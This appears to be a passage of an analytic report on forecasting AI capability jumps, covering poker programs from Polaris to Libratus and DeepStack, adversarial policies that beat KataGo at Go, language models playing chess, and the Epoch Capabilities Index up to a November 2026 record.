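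Reversing the cards cut the standard deviation from about 5,000 to 1,800 mbb per hand, but the standard error over 500 hands was still about 80 mbb. A side won a match if it finished more than 25 big blinds ahead, or 25 mbb a hand. That margin was well below the standard error, so two equally strong sides would have produced a winner in about three matches out of four. No match in either year gave a statistically significant result.

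Johanson, who had worked on Polaris, later reanalysed the matches in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016). Because he knew exactly how Polaris chose its actions, he could consider every hand with which it might have made the same bets, as well as the one it actually held. He also corrected for lucky cards. The two steps reduced the standard deviation for the 2007 matches to between 560 and 670 mbb. By this estimate Polaris was ahead in all four 2007 matches, by an average of about 50 mbb a hand, and three of the leads were statistically significant. So Polaris was probably already stronger than its opponents in the year it officially lost. The same analysis supports its victory in 2008.

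### Cepheus and the solution of the game

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, reported that their program Cepheus was almost perfect, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb a hand. They worked on the full game without grouping hands. Their variant of regret minimisation resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that did badly early on is tried again as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or 900 core-years, and needed 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

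"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime is too short to show that Cepheus is imperfect. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Even with the best possible counter-strategy, they would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

Cepheus also gave researchers a nearly perfect opponent for testing older programs. The table shows the results, with margins of error of about 3 mbb for all programs except PsOpti4, whose margin is 24 mbb. PsOpti4's exploitability is missing because the program plays too slowly for the calculation.

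| Year | Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | PsOpti4 | | 74.9 |
| 2007 | Hyperborean | 298 | 27.4 |
| 2007 | Polaris | 276 | 26.2 |
| 2008 | Hyperborean | 267 | 22.5 |
| 2008 | Polaris | 235 | 22.2 |
| 2009 | Hyperborean | 441 | 18.9 |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135 | 10.8 |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 106 | 8.0 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR | 37 | 9.2 |
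| 2014 | Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did a little better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but was much more exploitable. Its programmers had divided the game into fragments and solved them separately, which let them distinguish more hands but removed the mathematical guarantee. In 2012, CFR-BR cut exploitability by almost two thirds without any measurable gain against Cepheus. A forecaster with only match results would have missed both changes in exploitability.

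### Exploitability as a forecast

No one could have used exact exploitability to forecast the 2008 victory, since researchers couldn't calculate it for real programs until 2011. Even with those figures, the date would have been hard to predict, because the human champion's exploitability is unknown. Calculating it requires the probability of every action in every situation, and people can't supply these for their own play.

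A cautious forecaster might have waited for exploitability to fall below 50 mbb a hand before predicting a win over professionals, because below that level even the best possible opponent could not win at a professional's target rate. No program in the table reached that level before 2012, four years after Polaris won. Polaris's main strategy in 2008 could lose 235 mbb a hand, nearly a third as much as folding every time. But an opponent would have needed to know the whole strategy in advance to win that much, and Laak and Eslami had played only 2,000 hands each against Polaris the year before.

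Playing style also affected results. Polaris's only win of 2007 came with an aggressive strategy that deliberately departed from its estimate of perfect play. Laak and Eslami found this strategy much harder to play against than the standard one, even though the standard one came from a simplified game four times as large.

Losses to a perfect opponent are easier to compare between people and programs. After the announcement, Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play Cepheus. They ranked the 821 people who played at least 500 hands using half of each player's hands, then measured results on the other half to keep luck in the ranking from affecting them. The best fifth lost 87 mbb a hand, about as much as PsOpti4 from 2003 and four times as much as Polaris in 2008. The visitors may have been weaker or less careful than professionals in a match. This measure would still have shown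 programs overtaking strong amateurs, but it required a nearly perfect opponent, which didn't exist until six years after the professionals lost.

Exploitability seems better suited to forecasting when a program would solve the game, because the goal is a known zero, but the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Hyperborean's exploitability fell from 298 mbb in 2007 to 106 in 2011. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in 2013, while a constant percentage decline reaches 1 mbb only in 2029. Against the percentage trend, Cepheus was a jump of about 15 years, or less than seven if the trend runs from 2007 to CFR-BR in 2012.

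The size of the games that researchers could solve gave a better date. It grew from 3.9 million decision points in 2005 to 38 billion in 2012. At that rate, they would have reached the 14 trillion of limit hold'em in 2016, two years later than they did. This forecast was far more accurate than that of the researchers Koller and Pfeffer, who wrote in 1997 that no one was close to solving full-scale poker and that no one probably ever would. However, the trend did not show when a program would beat professionals.

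### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Go is far too large to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, but researchers can find a lower bound on it by training an opponent to beat that program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They kept KataGo fixed while the opponent learned from games against it, and let the opponent use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

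Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely. They then trained a second opponent against the protected version. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

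This opponent won 97% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo when KataGo searched enough positions to be much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, more than 2,000 times as many. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Yet ordinary amateurs easily beat the trained opponent, which beats KataGo, which beats strong humans, so Elo can't represent all three results. On its own, the opponent's 97% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points higher. The opponent also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, which it had never trained against. In an online comment, Wang calculated that the same score against the world's top human player would imply a place among the best 250 people, but the opponent lost to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur.

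Handicap stones fail as a measure of skill in the same way. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a strong KataGo player on the KGS server. The co-author even won after giving KataGo nine stones, which by the usual conversion would put the human nine grades above the program.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's rating was accurate for ordinary games, but those games almost never produced the positions in which it failed.

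KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a newer version that used only a little search. But after more training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network using much more search. Testing only against the original opponent would have made the problem look solved.

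Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three broader defences: KataGo's continued training on such positions, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a different type of neural network. The defences made attacks harder, but newly trained opponents still beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. One new opponent won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at a moderate level of search, but its win rate stalled at 4% at eight times that level. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack they already knew took little computing power, and thought that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. Most of the computing power would go into finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much as the defence in their nine-round experiment.

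## No-limit poker: two matches twenty months apart

Researchers can calculate exactly how far a limit hold'em program is from perfect play, but they can't do this for no-limit hold'em. The two games have the same cards and betting rounds, but a no-limit player can bet any whole number of chips up to everything they have left, so a single decision can have thousands of options instead of at most three. In the version researchers use, both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the first exact counts for this game, which has about 10^161 decision points, compared with about 10^13 in limit hold'em.

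No computer could go through all of these even once, so exact exploitability can't be calculated. The main evidence of how no-limit programs compared with the best human players therefore came from two matches that Carnegie Mellon University organised at a Pittsburgh casino. Its program Claudico lost the first in spring 2015, and its successor Libratus won the second in January 2017.

### The players and the results

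| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Program's result in chips | −732,713 | +1,766,250 |
| Program's result in mbb a hand | −92 | +147 |
| Standard error in mbb a hand | about 50 | about 40 |
| 95% range in mbb a hand | −189 to +5 | +70 to +224 |

The chip totals come from Ganzfried's *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The big blind was 100 chips, so the totals work out to a loss of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands in the first match and a win of 14.7 in the second, the figures poker players usually quote.

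Two-player no-limit has no official ranking. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, explains that the specialists draw up their own lists, based on who wins long matches and who refuses to play whom. Claudico's four opponents were Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. In one such list, posted in February 2015, Polk ranked himself first, Kim second, Li third and apparently Les somewhere in the top ten.

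Kim and Les returned in 2017, but Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay replaced Polk and Li, who had won the most against Claudico. Together, Kim and Les had almost broken even in 2015, losing about 10,000 chips over 40,000 hands. The 2017 team may therefore have been weaker, although one player's result over 20,000 hands depends heavily on luck.

Both matches used duplicate deals to reduce that luck, as the Polaris matches had. Each professional's partner, in another room, received the program's cards. In Ganzfried's example, a player wins 5,000 chips with a pair of aces against the program's kings, while the partner loses 10,000 with the kings against the program's aces. The two results together favour the program, although the first alone would suggest that the human played better. Duplicate deals can't remove all the luck. If a professional folds a hand and the program bets everything with the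 same cards in the other room, the next card affects the result at only one table.

### Was the first match a tie?

After the 2015 match, the university announced a "statistical tie" in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). Newspapers and magazines repeated this, and Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported a statistical draw.

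To check this, we need the standard error of the result, which is the standard deviation per hand divided by the square root of the number of hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, give a p-value of 0.0002 for its victory, treating the hands as independent. On a two-sided test, this puts the result about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 40 mbb a hand and the standard deviation about 14 big blinds. If hands varied as much in 2015, the standard error for Claudico's match was

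14,000 / √80,000 ≈ 49.5 mbb a hand.

This agrees with Ganzfried's statement that the loss was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, which implies a standard error between 47 and 56. These figures are approximate because the people and the programs adapted as they played, so the hands were not quite independent.

Claudico lost by about 1.85 standard errors. A program exactly as strong as the professionals would lose by at least that much only about 3% of the time, so "tie" is a misleading word for a result that just missed a conventional threshold for statistical significance. The result was as compatible with a true loss of 180 mbb a hand as with no loss. It is also about four times as likely if the professionals were 50 mbb a hand better, the margin they usually aim for, as if the two sides were equal. Ganzfried called the match a relatively decisive win for the humans.

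Tuomas Sandholm, who led both projects, had another argument for a tie. The Robot Report quotes him as pointing out that the professionals' lead was less than half of 1% of the 170 million chips bet during the match. But a good professional aims to win only 50 mbb per deal, which is five chips, or 0.24% of the average 2,125 chips bet per deal. The professionals' lead was almost twice that target.

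The match was too short to measure such differences well. In limit hold'em, it takes about 27,000 hands to distinguish a 50 mbb advantage from zero. The same test takes about 210,000 hands in no-limit, even with duplicate deals.

### Claudico's weakness and Libratus's methods

Like the older limit programs, Claudico followed a strategy that its developers had computed in advance for a much smaller game. That game grouped similar hands together and also allowed only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount that the small game didn't include, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random with the probability

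f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

of picking the smaller one. Here x is the bet as a fraction of the pot, and A and B are the nearest smaller and larger sizes. For a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, x is 0.2. If the nearest sizes are 0 and 0.25, then f is 1/6, so Claudico would act as if its opponent had bet nothing one time in six.

Claudico then acted on the wrong figure for the money at stake. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 chips but was following a strategy for having put in about 7,000. It folded, although it had a 33% chance of winning against its opponent's cards and needed only about 25% to justify a call. Polk considered such errors its biggest weakness, and the professionals could cause them deliberately by betting awkward amounts.

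Libratus avoided most of them by re-solving the rest of the hand during play. It began with a blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the game. From the third betting round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the cards on the table and the exact bets so far, and recalculated it each time the opponent bet. Claudico had re-solved only the last round.

Re-solving is harder in poker than in chess because the best way to play the rest of a hand depends on which cards each player is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how they would have played other hands. Claudico re-solved on the assumption that its opponent had followed the precomputed blueprint strategy so far, and an opponent who hadn't could exploit this. Libratus mostly used a safer method. Its calculation gave the opponent an imaginary option, for every hand they might hold, to stop and collect that hand's estimated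 value under the blueprint. Libratus then searched for a strategy that would make playing on worth less to the opponent than stopping. This limits how much an opponent can gain from the re-solving, provided the blueprint's estimates are reasonably accurate.

Brown and Sandholm tested a small version of poker with one bet size missing from the program's plan. Rounding the bet left an exploitability of 1,465 mbb a hand, compared with 119 for safe re-solving. They also tested parts of Libratus in the full game against Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 champion program.

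| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb a hand, with 95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its least likely actions | +18 ± 21 |
| With re-solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| With full re-solving | +63 ± 28 |

Libratus also repaired its blueprint each night. In the first betting round, it still rounded unfamiliar bet sizes. For the repairs, it picked about three sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size already in the blueprint, and calculated responses to those exact sizes. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus helped Libratus find and fix them. The tests against Baby Tartanian8 don't measure how much these repairs contributed.

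Computing use also grew, from over one million core hours for Claudico (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Claudico*) to about 25 million for Libratus. Of the 25 million, 13 million went to experiments and evaluation, 6 million to the blueprint, and about 3 million each to re-solving and overnight repair (Brown and Sandholm, *Libratus*). The blueprint alone was no better than Baby Tartanian8, so more computing power for the old method would probably not have been enough. But the new method also needed a lot of computing power, since re-solving used 50 supercomputer nodes for each game.

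### DeepStack and the correction for luck

A group led from the University of Alberta had meanwhile developed a similar method for its program DeepStack. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that re-solves at every decision, beginning with the first one in the hand. The program looks only a few actions ahead and considers only a few bet sizes of its own, which reduces each calculation to about ten million decision points. A neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth beyond that depth. DeepStack learned these estimates from millions of random poker situations and could act in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

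Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack online. DeepStack won by 492 milli-big-blinds (mbb) a hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220 mbb. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds a hand, well above the 14 in the Libratus match, which used duplicate deals and had different players.

Moravčík and colleagues reduced the margin of error with AIVAT, a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues had designed for this purpose (*AIVAT*, 2016). For each card the dealer turns over, AIVAT compares the program's expected winnings after that card with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the result. If a lucky card raises the expected winnings from one big blind to three, AIVAT subtracts two. It makes the same correction for the program's random choices, such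 as whether to bluff. It also averages over the private cards the program might have held, as in the later reanalysis of the Polaris matches.

AIVAT's corrections average out to zero over many hands, even if its estimates of expected winnings are poor, so it favours neither side. Poor estimates only mean that it removes less noise. With rough estimates, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 68%, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision. The same cut would have reduced the standard error of the Claudico match from about 50 mbb to 16. Duplicate deals had already removed some of the luck, so the real reduction would have been smaller, but even half as large a cut would probably have settled the argument about whether the match was a tie.

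Using DeepStack's own estimates, AIVAT gave a more precise result of 486 mbb a hand, with a margin of 40. Reaching that precision from chip counts alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands, and *PokerSkill* (2026) gives the same factor for a current test. Martin Sturc, who did best of the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands, won an average of 515 mbb a hand in chips. After the correction, his result was a loss of 70 mbb a hand, the only one of the 11 results that was not statistically significant.

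DeepStack's larger margin of victory doesn't show that it was stronger than Libratus. Its opponents were professionals but not specialists in this form of poker, and most didn't finish their matches. They competed for a top prize of 5,000 Canadian dollars, while the four players who faced Libratus shared 200,000 US dollars. Brown and Sandholm also point out that no one had shown DeepStack beating earlier programs. The two results are still good evidence that re-solving worked, since the groups developed it independently and both their programs beat professionals within the same three months.

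### Signs before January 2017

The yearly computer poker competitions gave little warning. Carnegie Mellon's programs won in 2014 and 2016, with no competition in 2015. In 2016 Baby Tartanian8 beat the next two programs by only 12 and 24 mbb a hand. These results showed several programs of nearly equal strength but gave no information about how far they all were from the best human players.

Tests against a worst-case opponent suggested that the programs were terrible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a test called local best response, which gives a minimum for a program's exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent would win from it. The tester knows the program's whole strategy and works out how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. The tester then chooses the action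 that would win the most if nobody bet again. The best possible opponent must win at least as much as the tester, because it could legally play the same way.

Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016, lost 4,020 and 3,302 mbb a hand in this test. Folding every hand loses only 750. Yet Claudico, which worked in much the same way, had lost just 92 mbb a hand to top professionals. As with Polaris in limit poker, Claudico's opponents didn't know its full strategy, so a forecaster who waited for exploitability to become small would have failed to predict Libratus's victory.

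Local best response can also miss weaknesses. One program lost 90 mbb a hand to the best possible opponent limited to the same few bet sizes, yet local best response, using those sizes, lost 536 mbb a hand to that program. Local best response also found no weakness in DeepStack, which is encouraging but doesn't show that DeepStack was close to perfect.

Lisý and Bowling concluded in December 2016 that approaching perfect play would take a substantial "paradigm shift". This was not an independent forecast, because both were developers of DeepStack, which finished its match against the professionals that month.

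Progress in solving parts of the game was a better sign. Polk told Ganzfried that Claudico was strongest in the last betting round, the only one it solved during play. Ganzfried wrote in 2015 that re-solving in earlier rounds could correct the errors about bet sizes. Researchers had published safe ways to re-solve in 2014, but programmers didn't use them for three years because the unsafe versions won more in matches between programs. Match results therefore hid the value of the method that later mattered most. Even someone who recognised its importance could not have used it to predict the date of the jump or its size in big blinds.

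Some people did expect a program to win soon. After the 2015 match, Les said that Claudico had improved hugely on the version from eight months earlier. Spice and Watts inferred that it might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. Their forecast extrapolated from one short interval, but it turned out to be close.

Most poker players seem to have drawn the opposite lesson, seeing Claudico's loss as a sign that programs were far from being a threat, according to a recollection quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). On the first day of the 2017 match, betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus, according to *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017). Those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of winning, before allowing for the bookmakers' profit. One win at such odds doesn't prove them wrong, but they clearly gave no warning of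 Libratus's victory.

### A jump or a fast trend

Between the two matches, the program's result improved by 239 mbb a hand. The standard error of this difference is about 63, so the true improvement was probably between 115 and 360. Even 115 would be large, but we can't tell from two matches whether there was a jump. Measuring a jump in years of progress requires knowing the earlier rate of progress, and no program had played top professionals at no-limit before 2015.

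The two match results fit two different histories equally well. Programs may have improved steadily, by about 12 mbb per hand each month, and matched the professionals around the beginning of 2016. Or they may have stayed well behind until Libratus began to re-solve whole rounds in late 2016.

Baby Tartanian8, which came between the two matches, offers weak evidence for the steady trend. Libratus beat the professionals by 147 mbb a hand and beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63. If winnings could be subtracted like Elo ratings, Baby Tartanian8 would have beaten the same professionals by 84 in early 2016. But the margin of error is about as large as that estimate, and people could have exploited the way Baby Tartanian8 rounded bets, which Libratus didn't do. A match against professionals in 2016 would have provided much better evidence.

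### Six players, and the best programs of 2026

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em. An equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average in a two-player game, but not in a six-player one. A six-player game can have many equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may not be in equilibrium together. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives this as a reason why Pluribus didn't aim for an equilibrium. Pluribus instead learned by self-play and searched for better moves during the game. Exploitability in its two-player sense was no longer a useful target, so match results became the main test.

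In one of these tests, Pluribus played at a table with five people. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists that test among the landmark applications of AIVAT.

Strong play had also come to require much less computing power. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes a program that looked only part of the way ahead and beat earlier top programs with a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports a program that was about level with Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner, after four days of training and without any search during play. The margin of error was still 37 mbb a hand after 900,000 hands.

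GTO Wizard AI is probably the strongest specialised program with published results in 2026. It is a commercial program that calculates its strategy during play and can handle more than two players, and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers test their own programs against it. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 mbb a hand over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 41. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63, and Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the 2016 version of Slumbot by 12. If these margins could be added, Libratus would be 75 mbb a hand ahead of Slumbot, and GTO Wizard AI about 120 ahead of Libratus. But winnings in poker don't have to add up, so only a direct match could show which is stronger.

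## Language models: game ratings and general capability scales from 2023 to 2026

Unlike the programs described so far, which were built to play chess, Go or poker, a language model learns to predict text. It learns much of its chess from the games and chess writing in its training data. The language models that do best on other tests often aren't the best at chess, which suggests that game ratings don't measure general ability.

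### A completion model that could play chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that continues whatever text it receives. Given a list of chess moves, it adds the next one. Grant Slatton reported in a widely shared post that it played at about 1800 Elo. *Debunking the Chessboard* then tested this claim against chess engines. Carlini (2023) noted in *Playing chess with large language models* that until that week, a machine-learning model played well only if its designers had given it the board, the pieces and the goal, and had trained it against itself.

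OpenAI's better-known chat models, which it trains further for conversation, seemed very weak by comparison. People posted videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves. But *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt. The completion model was therefore about 800 points stronger, which implies an expected score of 99% against the chat model.

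Newer chat models didn't close the gap. In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight had 13 language models play against Stockfish on its lowest setting. According to *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, the completion model did far better than any of the others. OpenAI described that model's abilities as similar to those of the GPT-3 era. GPT-4o, a chat model from May 2024, was about 16 points ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the general capability index described below, which equals two and a half years of progress at the rate of the time.

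Dynomight considered four explanations: chat training destroys large models' chess skill, OpenAI trained this model on more chess games, the models' designs differ, or different kinds of training data compete with each other. A week later Dynomight proposed a new theory, summarised by Willison (2024) in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Presenting the game as a conversation makes the moves much worse, and careful prompting brought GPT-4o close to the completion model. On a chart of chess ratings by year, that improvement would have looked like progress, although nobody had retrained GPT-4o.

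Large differences also appear between models of almost equal general ability. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* compares that model, from November 2025, with an OpenAI model released seven weeks earlier, evidently GPT-5 Pro. They are one point apart on the general index, but Claude solved 14% of a set of chess puzzles and the OpenAI model 48%. If each puzzle counts as an opponent of the same strength, the difference is

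400 × log10((0.48 / 0.52) / (0.14 / 0.86)) ≈ 300 Elo points.

The best model on the same page solves 79% of the puzzles, another 240 points or so.

### Ratings against engines and other models

One way to rate a language model is to have it play an engine of known strength. If it scores 64% against an engine set to 1700, its rating is about 1800. The result depends on how well the engine imitates a player of that level. Stockfish can weaken itself by choosing worse moves, so its mistakes differ from those of a person rated 1700. If a model loses every game even against the engine's lowest setting, the score doesn't show how much weaker the model is.

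Models can also play each other. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, launched Game Arena with eight models from six companies. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* describes a knockout tournament, followed by a permanent leaderboard with Elo-like ratings. OpenAI's o3 won the knockout. According to Chessdom, each pair of models played at least 40 matches for the leaderboard, using only text, without tools or any check on their moves.

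A knockout mostly identifies a winner, while the leaderboard also estimates the gaps between models. If two equal players play 40 games with no draws, the margin of error is about 110 Elo points either way. Playing 40 games against each of seven rivals, or 280 in total, cuts the margin to about 40 points.

The ban on tools matters even more than the number of games. A language model that could run Stockfish during the game would play at over 3000 Elo without understanding chess, and its rating would measure whether it could operate an engine. A forecaster who compared a result without tools to a later one with tools would see a jump of perhaps 1,500 points.

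After Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025, it and Gemini 3 Pro led the chess leaderboard. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant gain over the Gemini 2.5 models and cites the new models' written reasoning as evidence that they use familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. Gemini 3 Pro came out less than six months after the last version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even a large gain is weak evidence of the long-term rate of improvement.

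Poker is a slower test for a language model. DeepStack's 44,852 hands against professionals gave a margin of error of 40 milli-big-blinds per hand after a correction for luck. With the same precision per hand, 10,000 hands would give a margin of about 85. That is narrow enough to detect a model that plays worse than folding every hand, but too wide to distinguish a model that breaks even against professionals from one that beats them by 50 milli-big-blinds per hand.

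### How an illegal-move rule creates a jump

A language model writes its chess moves as text, so unlike an ordinary chess engine, it can make illegal moves, such as moving a piece that is no longer on the board. Some tests count the first illegal move as a loss, which can make steady progress look like a breakthrough.

Suppose a model makes 40 moves a game, and each has the same independent chance q of being illegal. Then

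chance of a game without an illegal move = (1 − q)^40

Suppose also that the model wins 90% of the games it finishes legally against a certain opponent and never draws. Its judgement of chess positions never changes. Only its share of illegal moves changes, falling by two percentage points each year.

| Year | Illegal moves | Games without an illegal move | Games won | Elo relative to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
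| 1 | 10% | 1.5% | 1.3% | −748 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.6% | 3.2% | −592 |
| 3 | 6% | 8.4% | 7.6% | −435 |
| 4 | 4% | 20% | 18% | −268 |
| 5 | 2% | 45% | 40% | −70 |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 90% | +382 |

The error rate falls in a straight line, so it shows no jump. The win rate more than doubles each year, and in year 6 it is 4.1 years ahead of where it would be if it had kept rising at its average rate over the first five years. Measured the same way, the jump in Elo is 1.7 years. Elo gives much better warning than the win rate because it already rises by more than 150 points a year while the model is still losing almost every game. The share of illegal moves gives the best warning, but reports of win rates usually omit it.

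Some leaderboards let a model try again after an illegal move. If the second attempt is just as likely to fail, a model with a 10% error rate fails twice on only 1% of its moves. It then finishes 67% of its games and wins 60%, up from 1.3%. This rule alone raises its rating by 820 Elo points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that has lost track of the position may well repeat the mistake.

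The same multiplication happens in other long tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models at first had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but half a year later won more than nine in ten runs at the base difficulty. A run is a long series of fights, and losing one ends it. If a run had 25 independent fights, a player who lost 9% of them would complete about one run in ten, and a player who lost 0.4% would complete nine in ten. These figures are only an illustration, because damage carries over between fights in the real game, but they show that a sudden rise in completed runs needn't mean an equally sudden change in skill.

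### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Companies and researchers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can't measure further progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a way to combine many benchmarks on one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

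expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The Elo formula has the same shape, with the opponent's rating in place of D and α fixed at about 0.0058 for every opponent. On the ECI, benchmarks take the place of opponents, and each has its own slope.

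The table compares two real benchmarks and a hypothetical one. Epoch estimates that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. The hypothetical benchmark, in the last column, has the same slope as ARC-AGI and a difficulty of 170.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Imaginary harder benchmark |
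|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 11% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% | 50% |
| 180 | 94% | 99.9% | 89% |

A forecaster who followed only ARC-AGI would see progress almost stop at an ECI of 160, where progress on the harder benchmark would seem to begin. The ECI rises by the same ten points in every row because Epoch uses models that take both tests to estimate how much harder one is than the other. The index can keep rising past each benchmark's ceiling as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

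Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale's zero point and the size of one point. The zero point and point size are arbitrary, as in Celsius, but they don't affect a jump measured in years of progress on a straight-line trend.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the logistic curve being the right shape for every benchmark and on short distances along the scale adding up to long ones. No single benchmark can distinguish between weak models from 2023 and also between the best models of 2026, so the distance from one group to the other is a sum of shorter distances measured by different benchmarks. Cauwet and colleagues found that in games, such a sum can differ from the gap in a direct match.

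Even if the ECI's points are equally spaced, a steady rise on the index can correspond to exponential growth in another measure. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

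Epoch also notes that ECI, like Elo, has no maximum. A perfect score on every benchmark would imply infinite capability, just as an unbeaten player would have an infinite rank on the Go server KGS. Epoch therefore treats 100% as 99.9%, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that treating 100% as 99.9% affects the results. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone places a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% places it 22 points above. The effect on a model's final ECI is much smaller when its other scores are less extreme.

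A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. Developers can also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which raises the models' ECI more than their usefulness. Epoch reduces this problem by running its own tests.

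### The record of November 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Before then, models gained about 6 ECI points a year. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the newer trend to 13 record-setting models, the last from June 2026.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the previous record as 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. The trend line predicts 167.9 for that date, so the jump is

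(174 − 167.9) / 14.2 ≈ 0.43 years,

or a little over five months. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next model on the trend runs from about 164.4 to 173.9 on that date. Measured from the two ends of the interval, Fable 5.2 was somewhere between level with the trend and eight months ahead of it. If the old trend had continued, a new model would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of scoring this high.

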